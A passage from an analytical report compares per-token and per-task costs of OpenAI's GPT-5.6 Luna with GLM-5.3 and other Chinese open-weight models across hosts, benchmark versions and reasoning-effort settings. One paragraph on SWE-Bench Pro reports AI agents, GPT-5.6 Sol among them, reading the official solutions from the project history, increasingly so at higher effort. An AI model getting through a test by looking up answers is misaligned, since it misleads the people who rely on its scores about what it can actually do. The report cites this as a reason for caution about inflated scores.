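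The cheap hosts may have lower costs, spare machines they want to fill or a wish to attract customers. They may also run a compressed copy of the model, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Compression saves memory and usually speeds up the model, but it can reduce quality. Cornelißen lists GLM-5.3 at 1,508 gigabytes uncompressed, 801 gigabytes in an 8-bit version and 467 gigabytes in one of the 4-bit versions. Two hosts that advertise GLM-5.3 might therefore be selling slightly different products, and a price table doesn't show which version each host runs.

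Most of the markups are on platforms that large businesses have already approved. A firm limited to Bedrock or Azure pays 20 or 25 percent more than Z.ai's price, and the cheapest offers come from hosts it would first have to vet. Friar was speaking to investors about business customers, and for many of those customers the higher prices in the table are the relevant ones.

### Both models on Bedrock

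Since October, customers have been able to buy both models on Bedrock, so their prices can be compared on the same platform. AWS aims to charge what OpenAI charges. In June, AWS stated in *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026) that its prices for two older models matched OpenAI's. Bedrock also matched the July cut to Luna's price on the same day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026).

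In August Luna cost $0.22 for input, $0.022 for cached input and $1.32 for output on Bedrock, 10 percent above OpenAI's standard price. Bedrock processed these requests within a chosen region, and AWS matched the higher rate OpenAI charges customers who need their data to stay in one place. AWS planned to add a global service that could send requests to any region with spare capacity, but had not yet published its price.

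At those rates, GLM-5.3 costs 7.6 times as much as Luna on Bedrock for input, 14 times as much for cached input and 4 times as much for output. The gap is wider than between the developers' own prices because AWS adds 20 percent to Z.ai's rates but only 10 percent to OpenAI's. The comparison slightly favours GLM-5.3, because CloudPrice's Bedrock figure for it appears to be for the global service, which tends to be cheaper.

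On the day Friar spoke, a Bedrock customer could have compared Luna only with GLM 5. GLM 5 cost $1.00 for input and $3.20 for output in the United States, so Luna was cheaper there as well, by a factor of 4.5 for input and 2.4 for output.

### A worked bill

Suppose a company sends a billion input tokens and receives 100 million output tokens. It might be processing 100,000 documents, each with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output. With no caching, Luna costs

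1,000 × $0.20 + 100 × $1.20 = $320

and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai costs

1,000 × $1.40 + 100 × $4.40 = $1,840.

On Bedrock, the GLM-5.3 bill rises to $2,208. Both models get cheaper if the requests share a lot of text. The last column of the next table shows the cost if 900 million of the billion input tokens come from the cache.

| Model and seller | No caching | 90 percent of input cached |
|---|---:|---:|
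| Luna, OpenAI | $320 | $158 |
| Luna, Amazon Bedrock | $352 | $174 |
| GLM-5.3, GMI Cloud | $920 | $407 |
| GLM-5.3, Weights & Biases | $1,050 | $546 |
| GLM-5.3, Z.ai | $1,840 | $814 |
| GLM-5.3, Amazon Bedrock | $2,208 | $977 |
| GLM-5.3, Microsoft Azure | $2,300 | $1,018 |

These totals leave out what some sellers charge for storing text in the cache. If the company stored all of its fresh input, that would add $5 to Luna's bill at OpenAI and $42 to GLM-5.3's on Bedrock.

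Caching narrows the gap slightly. GLM-5.3 from Z.ai costs 5.75 times as much as Luna without caching and about 5.2 times as much with it. Luna's price advantage is greatest on cached input, but cached tokens cost so little with either model that output then makes up most of the bill, and GLM-5.3 costs less than 4 times as much for output. A job with a lot of cached input and almost no output would push the ratio up towards 13. Long answers to short questions would bring it down towards 3.7, the lowest ratio that any mix of tokens can reach at Z.ai's prices.

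### Discounts and other exceptions

Customers who can wait for results pay less for GLM-5.3. Doubleword, Mistral and Bedrock offer batch processing at or near half price, which lowers Doubleword's uncached bill to $920. Another host, Sail, has a slower tier that charges $0.40 for input and $1.80 for output, which brings the bill to $580. Luna costs $320 at its ordinary price, with immediate answers.

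CloudPrice also lists a seller named Clf AI Gateway at $0.56 and $1.76, or $736 for the same work. At Luna's list price, that work would cost less than half as much. If "Clf" is short for Cloudflare, which is only a guess, the listing is relevant to the investor notes by 北向牧风, according to which Friar compared the two models on Cloudflare.

Large customers can negotiate prices with both GLM-5.3 hosts and OpenAI. Doubleword invites them to ask for bulk discounts on GLM-5.3, and other hosts surely negotiate in private. But to bring the uncached bill down to Luna's $320, Z.ai would have to cut its list price by 83 percent and GMI Cloud by 65 percent.

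Z.ai also sells coding subscriptions for $18 to $168 a month. Heavy users may pay much less per token than the list price, possibly less than Luna's price. But Z.ai sells these plans directly, so they fall outside a comparison of prices on cloud platforms.

Only one listing, for OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, would disprove Friar's claim. In November CloudPrice listed GLM-5.3 there at $0.0699 for input, $0.0689 for cached input and $1.40 for output. At those rates the uncached bill is $210, about a third less than with Luna. GLM-5.3 on OpenRouter would be cheaper than Luna for any uncached job with more than about 1.5 input tokens per output token.

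There are several reasons to doubt the listing:

- The input price is one-twentieth of Z.ai's, and about a tenth of GMI Cloud's.
- Cached input costs almost the same as fresh input. Other hosts typically take 80 to 90 percent off.
- OpenRouter's batch service, which ought to be cheaper, appears on the same page at $0.281 for input, four times the supposed standard rate.
- The output price is the same number as Z.ai's input price, which suggests that a figure may have landed in the wrong column.

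The OpenRouter rate may also have been a short promotion by one of the hosts behind OpenRouter. Even a genuine rate would make GLM-5.3 cheaper than Luna for only some customers. With 90 percent of the input cached, the OpenRouter bill is $209 and Luna's is $158, because Luna's cached rate is less than a third of OpenRouter's. The rate is also not relevant to what Friar said in September, when CloudPrice listed no rates below $1.40 and $4.40.

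GPT-6 Luna, the successor released in September, does the uncached job for $150, which is less than even the doubtful OpenRouter price.

### How far the comparison holds

Friar was right that Luna cost less per token than GLM-5.3, and the difference was large. Luna was cheaper for input, cached input and output than GLM-5.3 was at any host whose early September price is known, so it was cheaper for any mix of tokens. In November the same was true for every seller on CloudPrice except OpenRouter. The conclusion therefore hardly depends on which platform Friar had in mind, or on whether "cloud layer" was really "Cloudflare".

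Much of the margin comes from Friar's choice to compare Z.ai's large model with the cheapest GPT-5.6 model. GPT-5.6 Sol is a closer match for GLM-5.3. At their highest reasoning settings, Sol got 61 points and GLM-5.3 got 60 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Sol cost about $4 for input and $20 for output under the promotion running when Friar spoke. The billion-token job would have cost about $6,000 with Sol, more than three times what Z.ai charges for GLM-5.3.

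## The cost of a finished task

Per token, Luna costs between a thirteenth and a little over a quarter of what Z.ai charges for GLM-5.3. But the cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens a model uses and how often it succeeds, and both vary between models. Token size varies too. In *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) noted that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 splits text into smaller tokens than its predecessor, which can raise the token count by up to 35 percent. They treated this as a hidden price rise.

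Friar had made a similar argument seven weeks before the conference. In OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), she warned that a model with cheap tokens may need more attempts, time or human review. She advised finance chiefs to add up the full cost of the work, including staff time, retries and rework, and divide it by the number of tasks that met the required standard.

Suppose a firm spends $50 on tokens and $450 on staff time to review 200 contracts, and 160 of the reviews are acceptable. Each acceptable review costs $3.13. Halving the token price would lower that to $2.97, while getting 180 acceptable reviews for the original $500 would lower it to $2.78. Measuring cost per successful task suits OpenAI, whose larger models are expensive per token, but it is still a sensible way for a business to compare models.

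### When the cheaper model costs more

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of running every pair of eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks, ranging from competition mathematics to open-ended chat. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8 percent), the model with the lower list price cost more to run. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports that a revised version of the study found this in about one in three of 336 comparisons.

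Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had a list price 78 percent below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but cost 22 percent more over all nine sets, mainly because it used more reasoning tokens. On one competition problem, both models gave correct answers of about the same length, but GPT-5.2 used roughly 500 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used nearly 12,000. When Chen and colleagues left reasoning tokens out of the bills, the average number of reversals per set fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28 model pairs.

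In a more recent case, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 has cheaper tokens than the larger Opus 4.8, but Artificial Analysis calculated in *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) that it would cost more per task than Opus once its promotional price ended.

Luna would lose its price advantage over GLM-5.3 in this way only if it used almost four times as many tokens on a job that is nearly all output, or up to 13 times as many on one that is nearly all cached input. Gaps in that range do occur between models. Over the nine sets, Gemini 3 Flash used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens as Claude Opus 4.6. Price lists alone therefore can't show that Luna is cheaper per task.

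A few trial runs wouldn't show it either, because the cost of a single request varies too much. Chen and colleagues sent the same question to the same model repeatedly and found that the amount of reasoning varied by a factor of up to 9.7. In Moon's test on 30 mathematics problems, a typical call to Sonnet 5 at its default settings cost 4 cents and the most expensive cost 53 cents.

### How Artificial Analysis computes cost per task

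The best-known public figures for cost per task come from Artificial Analysis, which derives them from its Intelligence Index. Version 4.1 of the index, introduced in June, gave the most weight, 20 percent, to GDPval-AA, a test of professional work (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Terminal-Bench, in which a model operates a computer from the command line, counted for 16 percent, and a test using a simulated banking service counted for 14 percent. The rest covered science, programming, factual knowledge and reading long documents.

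The index score combines different kinds of measurement, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that the model finishes 60 percent of its tasks. Many of the tests count correct answers, usually allowing only one attempt at each question. For GDPval-AA, judges compare work by different models in pairs, and the results become a rating like a chess player's. Another component rewards models for not making up answers.

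For cost per task, the firm divides the token bill for each test by the number of tasks in it, then averages the results using the index weights:

cost per task = sum over all tests of (weight of the test × bill for the test / number of tasks in the test)

Artificial Analysis uses the developer's own prices or, if those are unavailable, the median across hosts, according to its *Benchmarking Methodology*. For GLM-5.3, it uses Z.ai's list price. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the firm combines token counts from the seller with separate measurements of how often the cache supplies the input.

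Unlike Friar's measure, this one divides by all tasks, including failures, so it is a cost per attempt. It also leaves out staff time, which Friar's includes. Research of this kind often omits such costs. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), which reconstructs the cost of coding agents from their token records, also excludes human review, along with hosting and outside tools.

### Luna and GLM-5.3 on the same index

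Version 4.1.1 of the index was current when Friar spoke, and it has scores for both models. GLM-5.3 scored 60 at maximum reasoning effort and cost $0.68 per task, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, dates that score to 18 August. Luna scored 52 at maximum effort in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna*.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) put Luna's cost at $0.21 per task on 9 July, before the 80 percent price cut. The same work would cost about $0.04 after the cut, while Notebookcheck, a technology site, put it at roughly $0.05. The July figure comes from version 4.1, but Artificial Analysis (2026) described the change to version 4.1.1 as minor, with slightly higher scores and largely the same rankings.

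| Model at maximum effort | Index score, version 4.1.1 | Cost per task |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | about $0.04 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | $0.68 |

An attempt with GLM-5.3 therefore cost about 16 times as much as one with Luna. Even the 13-fold price gap on cached input can't fully explain that difference, so GLM-5.3 almost certainly used more tokens per task as well. Comparing the models by task strengthens Friar's claim about cost, at least on this mix of work.

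But GLM-5.3 also scored eight points higher. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, is a closer match for Luna. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored both models at 51, with Luna costing $0.21 per task and GLM-5.2 costing $0.32. At Luna's new price, GLM-5.2 would cost about eight times as much per task for the same score. That is strong evidence that OpenAI had undercut an important Chinese model of similar quality. GLM-5.3 then improved on that quality, but at more than twice GLM-5.2's cost per task.

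### What reasoning effort does to Luna

Luna scored 52 only at its highest effort setting. OpenAI's documentation gives medium as the default, and Moon confirmed this with a test request. At medium effort, Luna scored 39, which is 21 points below GLM-5.3 at maximum effort.

The first column below comes from version 4.1.1. The others come from version 4.3.2, which Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Claude Sonnet 5* used in late September, after the price cut.

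| Luna's effort setting | Score, v4.1.1 | Score, v4.3.2 | Cost per task, v4.3.2 | Output tokens per task, v4.3.2 | Time per task, v4.3.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 52 | 37 | $0.18 | 41,000 | 257 seconds |
| Extra high | 50 | 35 | $0.09 | 24,000 | 147 seconds |
| High | 47 | 32 | $0.04 | 14,000 | 97 seconds |
| Medium | 39 | 25 | $0.02 | 4,000 | 32 seconds |
| Low | 34 | 21 | $0.01 | 3,000 | 17 seconds |
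| No reasoning | 27 | 16 | $0.01 | 2,000 | 13 seconds |

Going from medium to maximum effort raises Luna's score in version 4.3.2 by about half and its cost ninefold. Most of the improvement comes from the step to high effort, which only doubles the cost. A firm that wants value from Luna would probably start at high effort.

Higher effort settings waste money on tasks that the model can already do. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models, including Luna and GLM-5.2, at several effort settings. On the programming tasks that Luna solved at every setting, higher effort made the work up to 5.34 times as expensive. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-6 Astra, a much larger OpenAI model. At maximum effort, Astra typically cost 5.3 times as much as at medium effort on the same task and scored no higher.

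Turning reasoning off can also make a task more expensive. On one set of agent tasks in Sun and colleagues' study, Luna averaged 21.5 calls per task without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. Each call re-sent the growing history, so the tasks cost 4.58 times as much without reasoning, even though Luna produced no reasoning tokens.

### The newer versions of the index

Artificial Analysis changed the index several times during the autumn, and both models' figures moved sharply. In version 4.3, according to its announcement, it adopted a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and replaced the banking test with its own run of AutomationBench. By version 4.3.2, Luna's score at maximum effort had fallen from 52 to 37 and its cost per task had risen from about $0.04 to $0.18, although neither the model nor its price had changed.

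GLM-5.3's figures changed even more. In version 5.0.2, the newest, Artificial Analysis scores it 32 at maximum effort, with each task costing $5.01 and taking 24.9 minutes. At low effort it scores 23 and takes 11.6 minutes. GLM-5.3's $5.01 isn't comparable to Luna's $0.18, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. It can be compared with the cost of Z.ai's own GLM-5.3-Flash, which scores 28 at $0.58 per task in version 5.0.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash*.

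The costs rose because the new tasks are longer. In one of them, AA-Briefcase, a model gets a folder of business documents and can take up to 500 turns to produce a report or spreadsheet. The history is sent to the model again on each turn, and it keeps growing. Over the whole index, GLM-5.3 took in 10.3 billion tokens and produced 135 million, or 76 tokens of input for each token of output. At Z.ai's rates, the output cost about $600, and the input would have cost at least $2,700 even if all of it had been cached.

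This mix of tokens would favor Luna on price. If Luna used the same number of each type of token, it would cost about a ninth to a seventh as much as GLM-5.3, depending on how much of the input came from the cache. But it might use more or fewer tokens, and it would probably complete fewer of the tasks.

### Adding the cost of failure

To get from cost per attempt to Friar's cost per success, one has to include failures and the cost of finding them. Let *c* be the model's cost for one attempt, *k* the cost of checking the result and *p* the chance of success. A customer who tries again after each failure needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so

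expected cost = (*c* + *k*) / *p*

Luna is the cheaper choice when its success rate, as a share of GLM-5.3's, is higher than

(*c*<sub>Luna</sub> + *k*) / (*c*<sub>GLM</sub> + *k*)

With *c* at $0.04 for Luna and $0.68 for GLM-5.3, the break-even point depends heavily on the cost of checking.

| Cost of checking one attempt | Share of GLM-5.3's success rate that Luna needs |
|---:|---:|
| $0 | 6% |
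| $0.10 | 18% |
| $0.50 | 46% |
| $2 | 76% |
| $10 | 94% |

If checking is free, Luna can fail far more often than GLM-5.3 and still be cheaper. This is roughly the situation of a programmer whose software tests run automatically. A check that costs $2 changes the result. That is only about three and a half minutes of work at $33.54 an hour, the average American wage that Sun and colleagues use.

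Suppose each check costs $2 and GLM-5.3 succeeds 80 percent of the time. Each success then costs $2.68 / 0.80, or $3.35. If Luna succeeds 65 percent of the time, each success costs $2.04 / 0.65, or $3.14, which is slightly cheaper than GLM-5.3. At 55 percent, each success costs $3.71, which is more expensive. Tokens account for 2 percent of Luna's cost in both cases.

The index scores give a rough idea of how the two models compare, although they aren't success rates. Luna's 52 is 87 percent of GLM-5.3's 60. If the success rates had the same ratio, Luna would be cheaper as long as checking a result cost less than about $4. At the default medium effort, Luna's score of 39 is only 65 percent of GLM-5.3's, and the limit would drop to about $1.20, or two minutes of someone's time. So on Friar's own measure, Luna is probably cheaper where software can check the results, but may well be more expensive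 where a skilled person has to read every one.

The formula favors Luna in assuming that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last, because a model that fails a task once is often likely to fail it again. A customer could instead try Luna first and send only the failures to GLM-5.3. If checking is free and Luna succeeds 65 percent of the time, this costs $0.04 + 0.35 × $0.68, or $0.28 per task, compared with $0.68 for sending everything to GLM-5.3. If each check costs $2, trying Luna first costs $2.98 per task, compared with $2.68, because the customer pays for two checks on every task that Luna fails. Trying Luna first is cheaper only if Luna's success rate is above the percentage in the table.

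The formula also assumes that the check catches every failure. A wrong answer that gets through can cost far more than running either model, and in that case the more reliable model is worth paying for.

### Tests outside the index

Independent tests of Luna and GLM-5.3 on the same tasks seem rare outside Artificial Analysis. The study by Sun and colleagues comes close, because it includes GLM-5.2, which has the same base model as GLM-5.3. Several of its authors work at Together AI, which sells hosted GLM models, but the results don't obviously favour either side.

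They tested a version of the Luna-first approach that used only one model at a time. The model first tried each task at its lowest reasoning setting, then tried again at its highest only if the first attempt failed an outside check. This solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting, for every model on every test. It was also cheaper for seven of the eight models on a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming problems, but for only four on Terminal-Bench. For the other four, including Luna and GLM-5.2, it solved more tasks but cost more.

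The correction to SWE-Bench Pro is a reason to be cautious about scores at high effort. In the original version, agents could find the official solution in the project's stored history. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at extra high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's success rate at extra high effort fell from 77.3 to 59.1 percent, and all eight models did worse at their highest settings. A company's own tasks don't come with an answer to look up, so a model may fail more often on them than in tests.

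OpenAI claimed in July that Luna outperforms Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at an estimated cost per task nearly 99 percent lower. This supports the view that Luna is good value, but OpenAI chose the test and the competitor, which wasn't a Chinese model.

### What speed adds to the bill

Speed doesn't change the token bill, but it matters when someone is waiting. Luna produced between 107 and 123 tokens per second in early September, depending on the effort setting, and up to 160 later that month. Artificial Analysis lists GLM-5.3 at 80. The firm measures speed in a standard token for all models, so differences in how models divide text don't distort the results.

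Sun and colleagues estimate the cost of waiting by multiplying the time a model spends generating tokens by the average wage. At 120 tokens per second, Luna generates 10,000 tokens in 83 seconds, which adds $0.78 to the cost. At 80 tokens per second, GLM-5.3 takes 125 seconds, which adds $1.16. The 38-cent difference is about nine times the price of a whole task on Luna in version 4.1.1.

Because Luna is faster, including the cost of waiting increases its dollar saving per attempt, but it can't fail as often and still be cheaper per finished task. With the wait included, an attempt costs $0.82 with Luna and $1.84 with GLM-5.3. Even if checking the results is free, Luna needs a little under half of GLM-5.3's success rate to match its cost per finished task, up from 6 percent of that rate without the wait.

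This method overstates the cost if people do other work while the model runs, and waiting adds no cost to jobs that run overnight. It makes most sense for short exchanges in which a person waits for each reply, but Luna isn't always faster in those. At maximum effort, Luna reasons for about 123 seconds before it starts to answer, compared with about 69 seconds for GLM-5.3. Luna's delay drops to 35 seconds at extra high effort and to about 2 seconds at medium, but its answers are weaker at medium.

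Hosts of the same open-weight model also differ widely in speed and delay, according to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026). Slow service could cancel out what a company saves by choosing the cheapest host for GLM-5.3, and paying Z.ai's full price doesn't guarantee fast service.

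## How Chinese open-weight models are priced

When Friar spoke, Z.ai was already selling GLM-5.3-Flash, which it released on 26 August 2026, at a lower list price than Luna. GLM-5.3-Flash costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, compared with $0.20 and $1.20 for Luna. The earlier example job, with a billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens, costs $200 with GLM-5.3-Flash and $320 with Luna. The broad claim that Luna is cheaper than Chinese open-weight models in general was therefore wrong at list prices that day.

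OpenAI's claim is closer to true for customers who buy only through a large American cloud platform, because those platforms were slow to add the newest Chinese models. GPT-6 Luna, released two weeks after Friar's remark, also undercut most of the Chinese developers' own prices.

### GLM-5.3-Flash beside Luna

*GLM-5.3-Flash pricing* (Adi, 2026) describes a launch promotion that halved the model's list prices to $0.075 for input and $0.25 for output. At those rates, the billion-token job costs $100.

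Luna is cheaper only for cached input, at $0.02 compared with Z.ai's full rate of $0.03. This seldom makes Luna cheaper overall. If 90 percent of the input comes from the cache, the job costs $92 with GLM-5.3-Flash and $158 with Luna. Luna costs less only when a job has more than 70 cached tokens for every output token, and the ratio must be higher if some of the input is uncached. A long agent task can reach that ratio.

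GLM-5.3-Flash also scores higher than Luna. Z.ai's documentation lists its score as 57 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, at a discounted cost of $0.045 per task. Without the discount, a task costs about $0.09.

| Model at maximum effort | Score, version 4.1.1 | Cost per task |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | about $0.04 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 57 | $0.09, or $0.045 with the launch discount |
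| GLM-5.3 | 60 | $0.68 |

At full price, GLM-5.3-Flash costs about twice as much per task as Luna even though most of its tokens are cheaper, so it must use many more of them. Chen and colleagues found the same kind of price reversal among other reasoning models.

As with GLM-5.3, the better buy depends on the cost of checking the work. If the two models' success rates have the same ratio as their scores, 52 to 57, GLM-5.3-Flash is cheaper per successful task once a check costs more than about 48 cents, which is less than a minute's pay at the average American wage.

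GLM-5.3-Flash scores three points lower than GLM-5.3 but costs less than a seventh as much per task, so GLM-5.3 also looks like an odd choice for a customer who cares about cost.

It still led Luna after the index changed in the autumn. In mid-September it scored 42 in version 4.3, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026). Luna scored 37 in version 4.3.2 later that month, at $0.18 per task. The two versions are close enough to compare, since a DeepSeek model scored 40 in one and 39 in the other. Its score of 28 in version 5.0.2 can't be compared with Luna's 37, because version 4.3.2 used easier tests. Artificial Analysis also found it slow in version 5.0.2, at almost 43 minutes per task, while the median for similar models was about 14 minutes.

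### What the other developers charge

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, charges twice as much during peak hours as at other times. Peak hours are 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday, which fall within the Chinese working day. An American office that uses the model during its own working day pays the off-peak rate.

The next table compares each Chinese model's uncached bill for the billion-token job with Luna's bill in September ($320) and GPT-6 Luna's in December ($150). A ratio below 1 means the Chinese model is cheaper. The December column assumes the developers have kept their autumn prices. All prices are the developers' own except MiniMax M3's, which is what LLMBase, a European host, charges.

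| Model | Input | Output | Bill | Relative to Luna, September | Relative to Luna, December |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.15 | $0.50 | $200 | 0.63 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 | $210 | 0.66 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, off-peak | $0.22 | $0.66 | $286 | 0.89 | retired |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.30 | $1.20 | $420 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | $0.40 | $1.40 | $540 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
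| DeepSeek V4 Flash, peak | $0.44 | $1.32 | $572 | 1.8 | retired |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | $0.66 | $1.98 | $858 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak | $1.32 | $3.96 | $1,716 | 5.4 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $1,840 | 5.8 | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $4,500 | 14 | 30 |

The V4 Flash and V4 Pro rates come from the version of DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* published shortly before V4.1 Flash came out. V4 Flash was the cheap DeepSeek model on sale when Friar spoke. For this job, it cost about a tenth less than Luna off-peak and almost twice as much as Luna at peak.

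At the beginning of August, V4 Flash was much cheaper than Luna at any hour, so the broad claim would have looked considerably worse then. DeepSeek charged $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output after a July update, so the job would have cost $168. The updated model scored 50 on the index, one point behind Luna at maximum effort, according to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. By early September, DeepSeek had raised the off-peak input rate by more than half and more than doubled the off-peak output rate.

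DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash on 10 September, two days after Friar's remark, and lowered the price again. In Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max)とGLM-5.3 (Max)*, V4.1 Flash scores 39 in version 4.3.2, two points more than GPT-5.6 Luna, and costs $0.27 per task, 50% more than Luna. Artificial Analysis used DeepSeek's peak rates, but a task costs about $0.14 off-peak. Off-peak hours cover the normal American working day, so an American company could use V4.1 Flash then and get a slightly higher score than Luna's for less money.

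GLM-5.3 scores 45 in the same version and costs $2.01 per task, about 11 times as much as Luna. The cost gap between the two models Friar named is therefore still large on harder tasks.

The most expensive model in the table is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It costs as much per token as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at its standard price, and more than OpenAI's mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra at $2 and $12. Alibaba's newest large model, Qwen3.8, isn't built to compete with Luna on price either. It has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them for each token, more than twice as many as GLM-5.3 does. Yet reports about "Chinese open-source models" often group all of these models together as cheap.

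GPT-6 Luna is cheaper than every model in the table on this job. Yotta Labs pointed out that a job that re-sends the same text many times can still cost less with V4.1 Flash, because DeepSeek charges $0.003 for cached input off-peak, less than a third of GPT-6 Luna's $0.01.

### What the large American platforms sold

In February 2026, AWS added six Chinese models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai to Bedrock. AWS advertised "frontier-class performance at significantly lower inference costs" in *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). By August, Luna's price cut had made that advertised cost advantage harder to maintain.

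Bedrock was also a generation behind. On 12 August it offered DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5, GLM 5 and several Qwen3 models, according to AWS Deployment Reference's *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026). It did not offer DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 or Qwen3.8. Customers couldn't import the newer models' weights into Bedrock themselves, because its import service didn't support their architectures.

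The following prices come from AWS's August list. They are US prices, except those for Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 235B, which are for Sydney, where AWS typically charges about 3 percent more.

| Model on Bedrock, August | Input | Output | Bill | Relative to Luna on Bedrock |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM 4.7 Flash | $0.07 | $0.40 | $110 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 32B | $0.15 | $0.62 | $216 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | $0.15 | $1.20 | $270 | 0.77 |
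| Qwen3 235B | $0.23 | $0.91 | $317 | 0.90 |
| *GPT-5.6 Luna* | $0.22 | $1.32 | $352 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $420 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | $0.50 | $1.20 | $620 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.62 | $1.85 | $805 | 2.3 |
| GLM 4.7 | $0.60 | $2.20 | $820 | 2.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.60 | $3.00 | $900 | 2.6 |
| GLM 5 | $1.00 | $3.20 | $1,320 | 3.8 |

On Bedrock, Luna was cheaper than the strongest model from every Chinese developer except possibly Alibaba, which had models priced both above and below Luna. The models that cost less than Luna were mostly small or old. GLM 4.7 Flash, which AWS described as a lightweight alternative, cost less than a third as much as Luna and may be adequate for sorting emails or pulling dates out of invoices.

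Caching would have helped Luna further, because AWS listed a discounted rate for Luna's cached input but none for the Chinese models. With 90 percent of the input cached, Luna's bill falls to $174. If the Chinese models get no caching discount, only GLM 4.7 Flash is still cheaper. AWS halves the Chinese models' prices for work that can wait, which brings MiniMax M2.5 down to $210.

The delay in adding new models made DeepSeek more expensive for Bedrock customers. In early August, DeepSeek charged $168 directly for the job with V4 Flash, while AWS charged $805 with the older V3.2. A company that had to stay on Bedrock could reasonably have concluded that Luna was much cheaper than DeepSeek, while a developer with a DeepSeek account would have found Luna more expensive.

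Microsoft eventually offered GLM-5.3-Flash. CloudPrice lists it on Azure at $0.188 for input and $0.625 for output, which includes the same 25 percent markup that Azure adds to GLM-5.3. The job costs about $250 there, still less than with GPT-5.6 Luna but more than with GPT-6 Luna. AWS's November documentation listed GLM-5.3 but not the Flash model. Specialist hosts were quicker to offer it, and Artificial Analysis now tracks 22 companies selling it, including the American firms Baseten and CoreWeave.

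The broadest version of the claim covers open-source rivals in general, which include American models. In August, Bedrock charged $0.14 and $0.40 for Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B and $0.15 and $0.65 for NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3 Super. Both cost less per token than Luna, as does OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, at about $0.15 and $0.62 in Sydney.

### Licences and competition among hosts

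Open licences keep prices down by letting hosts compete, but several Chinese developers have restricted that competition in their newest licences. Cornelißen reports the terms for GLM-5.3, and Yotta Labs reports those for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. AWS Deployment Reference gives the terms for the other models as of August.

| Model | Licence | Main condition for a company selling access |
|---|---|---|
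| DeepSeek V4 Flash, V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash | MIT | Keep the copyright notice |
| GLM-5.2 | MIT | Keep the copyright notice |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's own | Pass a security review if revenue exceeds $10 billion over twelve months |
| Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 | Apache 2.0 | No user or revenue limit |
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba's own | Get a separate licence if the hosting business exceeds $50 million over twelve months |
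| Kimi K2.5 | Modified MIT | Display the model's name above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Sign a separate agreement with Moonshot |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax's own | Credit MiniMax and follow a list of prohibited uses |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax's own | Get written permission for any commercial use |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences that let anyone use and sell the work. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have all moved from terms like these to stricter ones, and MiniMax has tightened its own terms. A host that needs Moonshot's agreement to sell Kimi K3 may have to pay Moonshot or accept a minimum price. This could help explain why Kimi K3 is expensive, though its large size may also contribute.

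DeepSeek's permissive licence has produced more competition. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists nine sellers, including DeepSeek itself, with peak-hour prices of $0.135 to $0.30 for input and $0.42 to $1.20 for output. DeepInfra, which had the lowest output price, was running a 30 percent promotion. Luminal charges $0.135 for input and $0.54 for output at all hours, which is less than DeepSeek's own off-peak rate.

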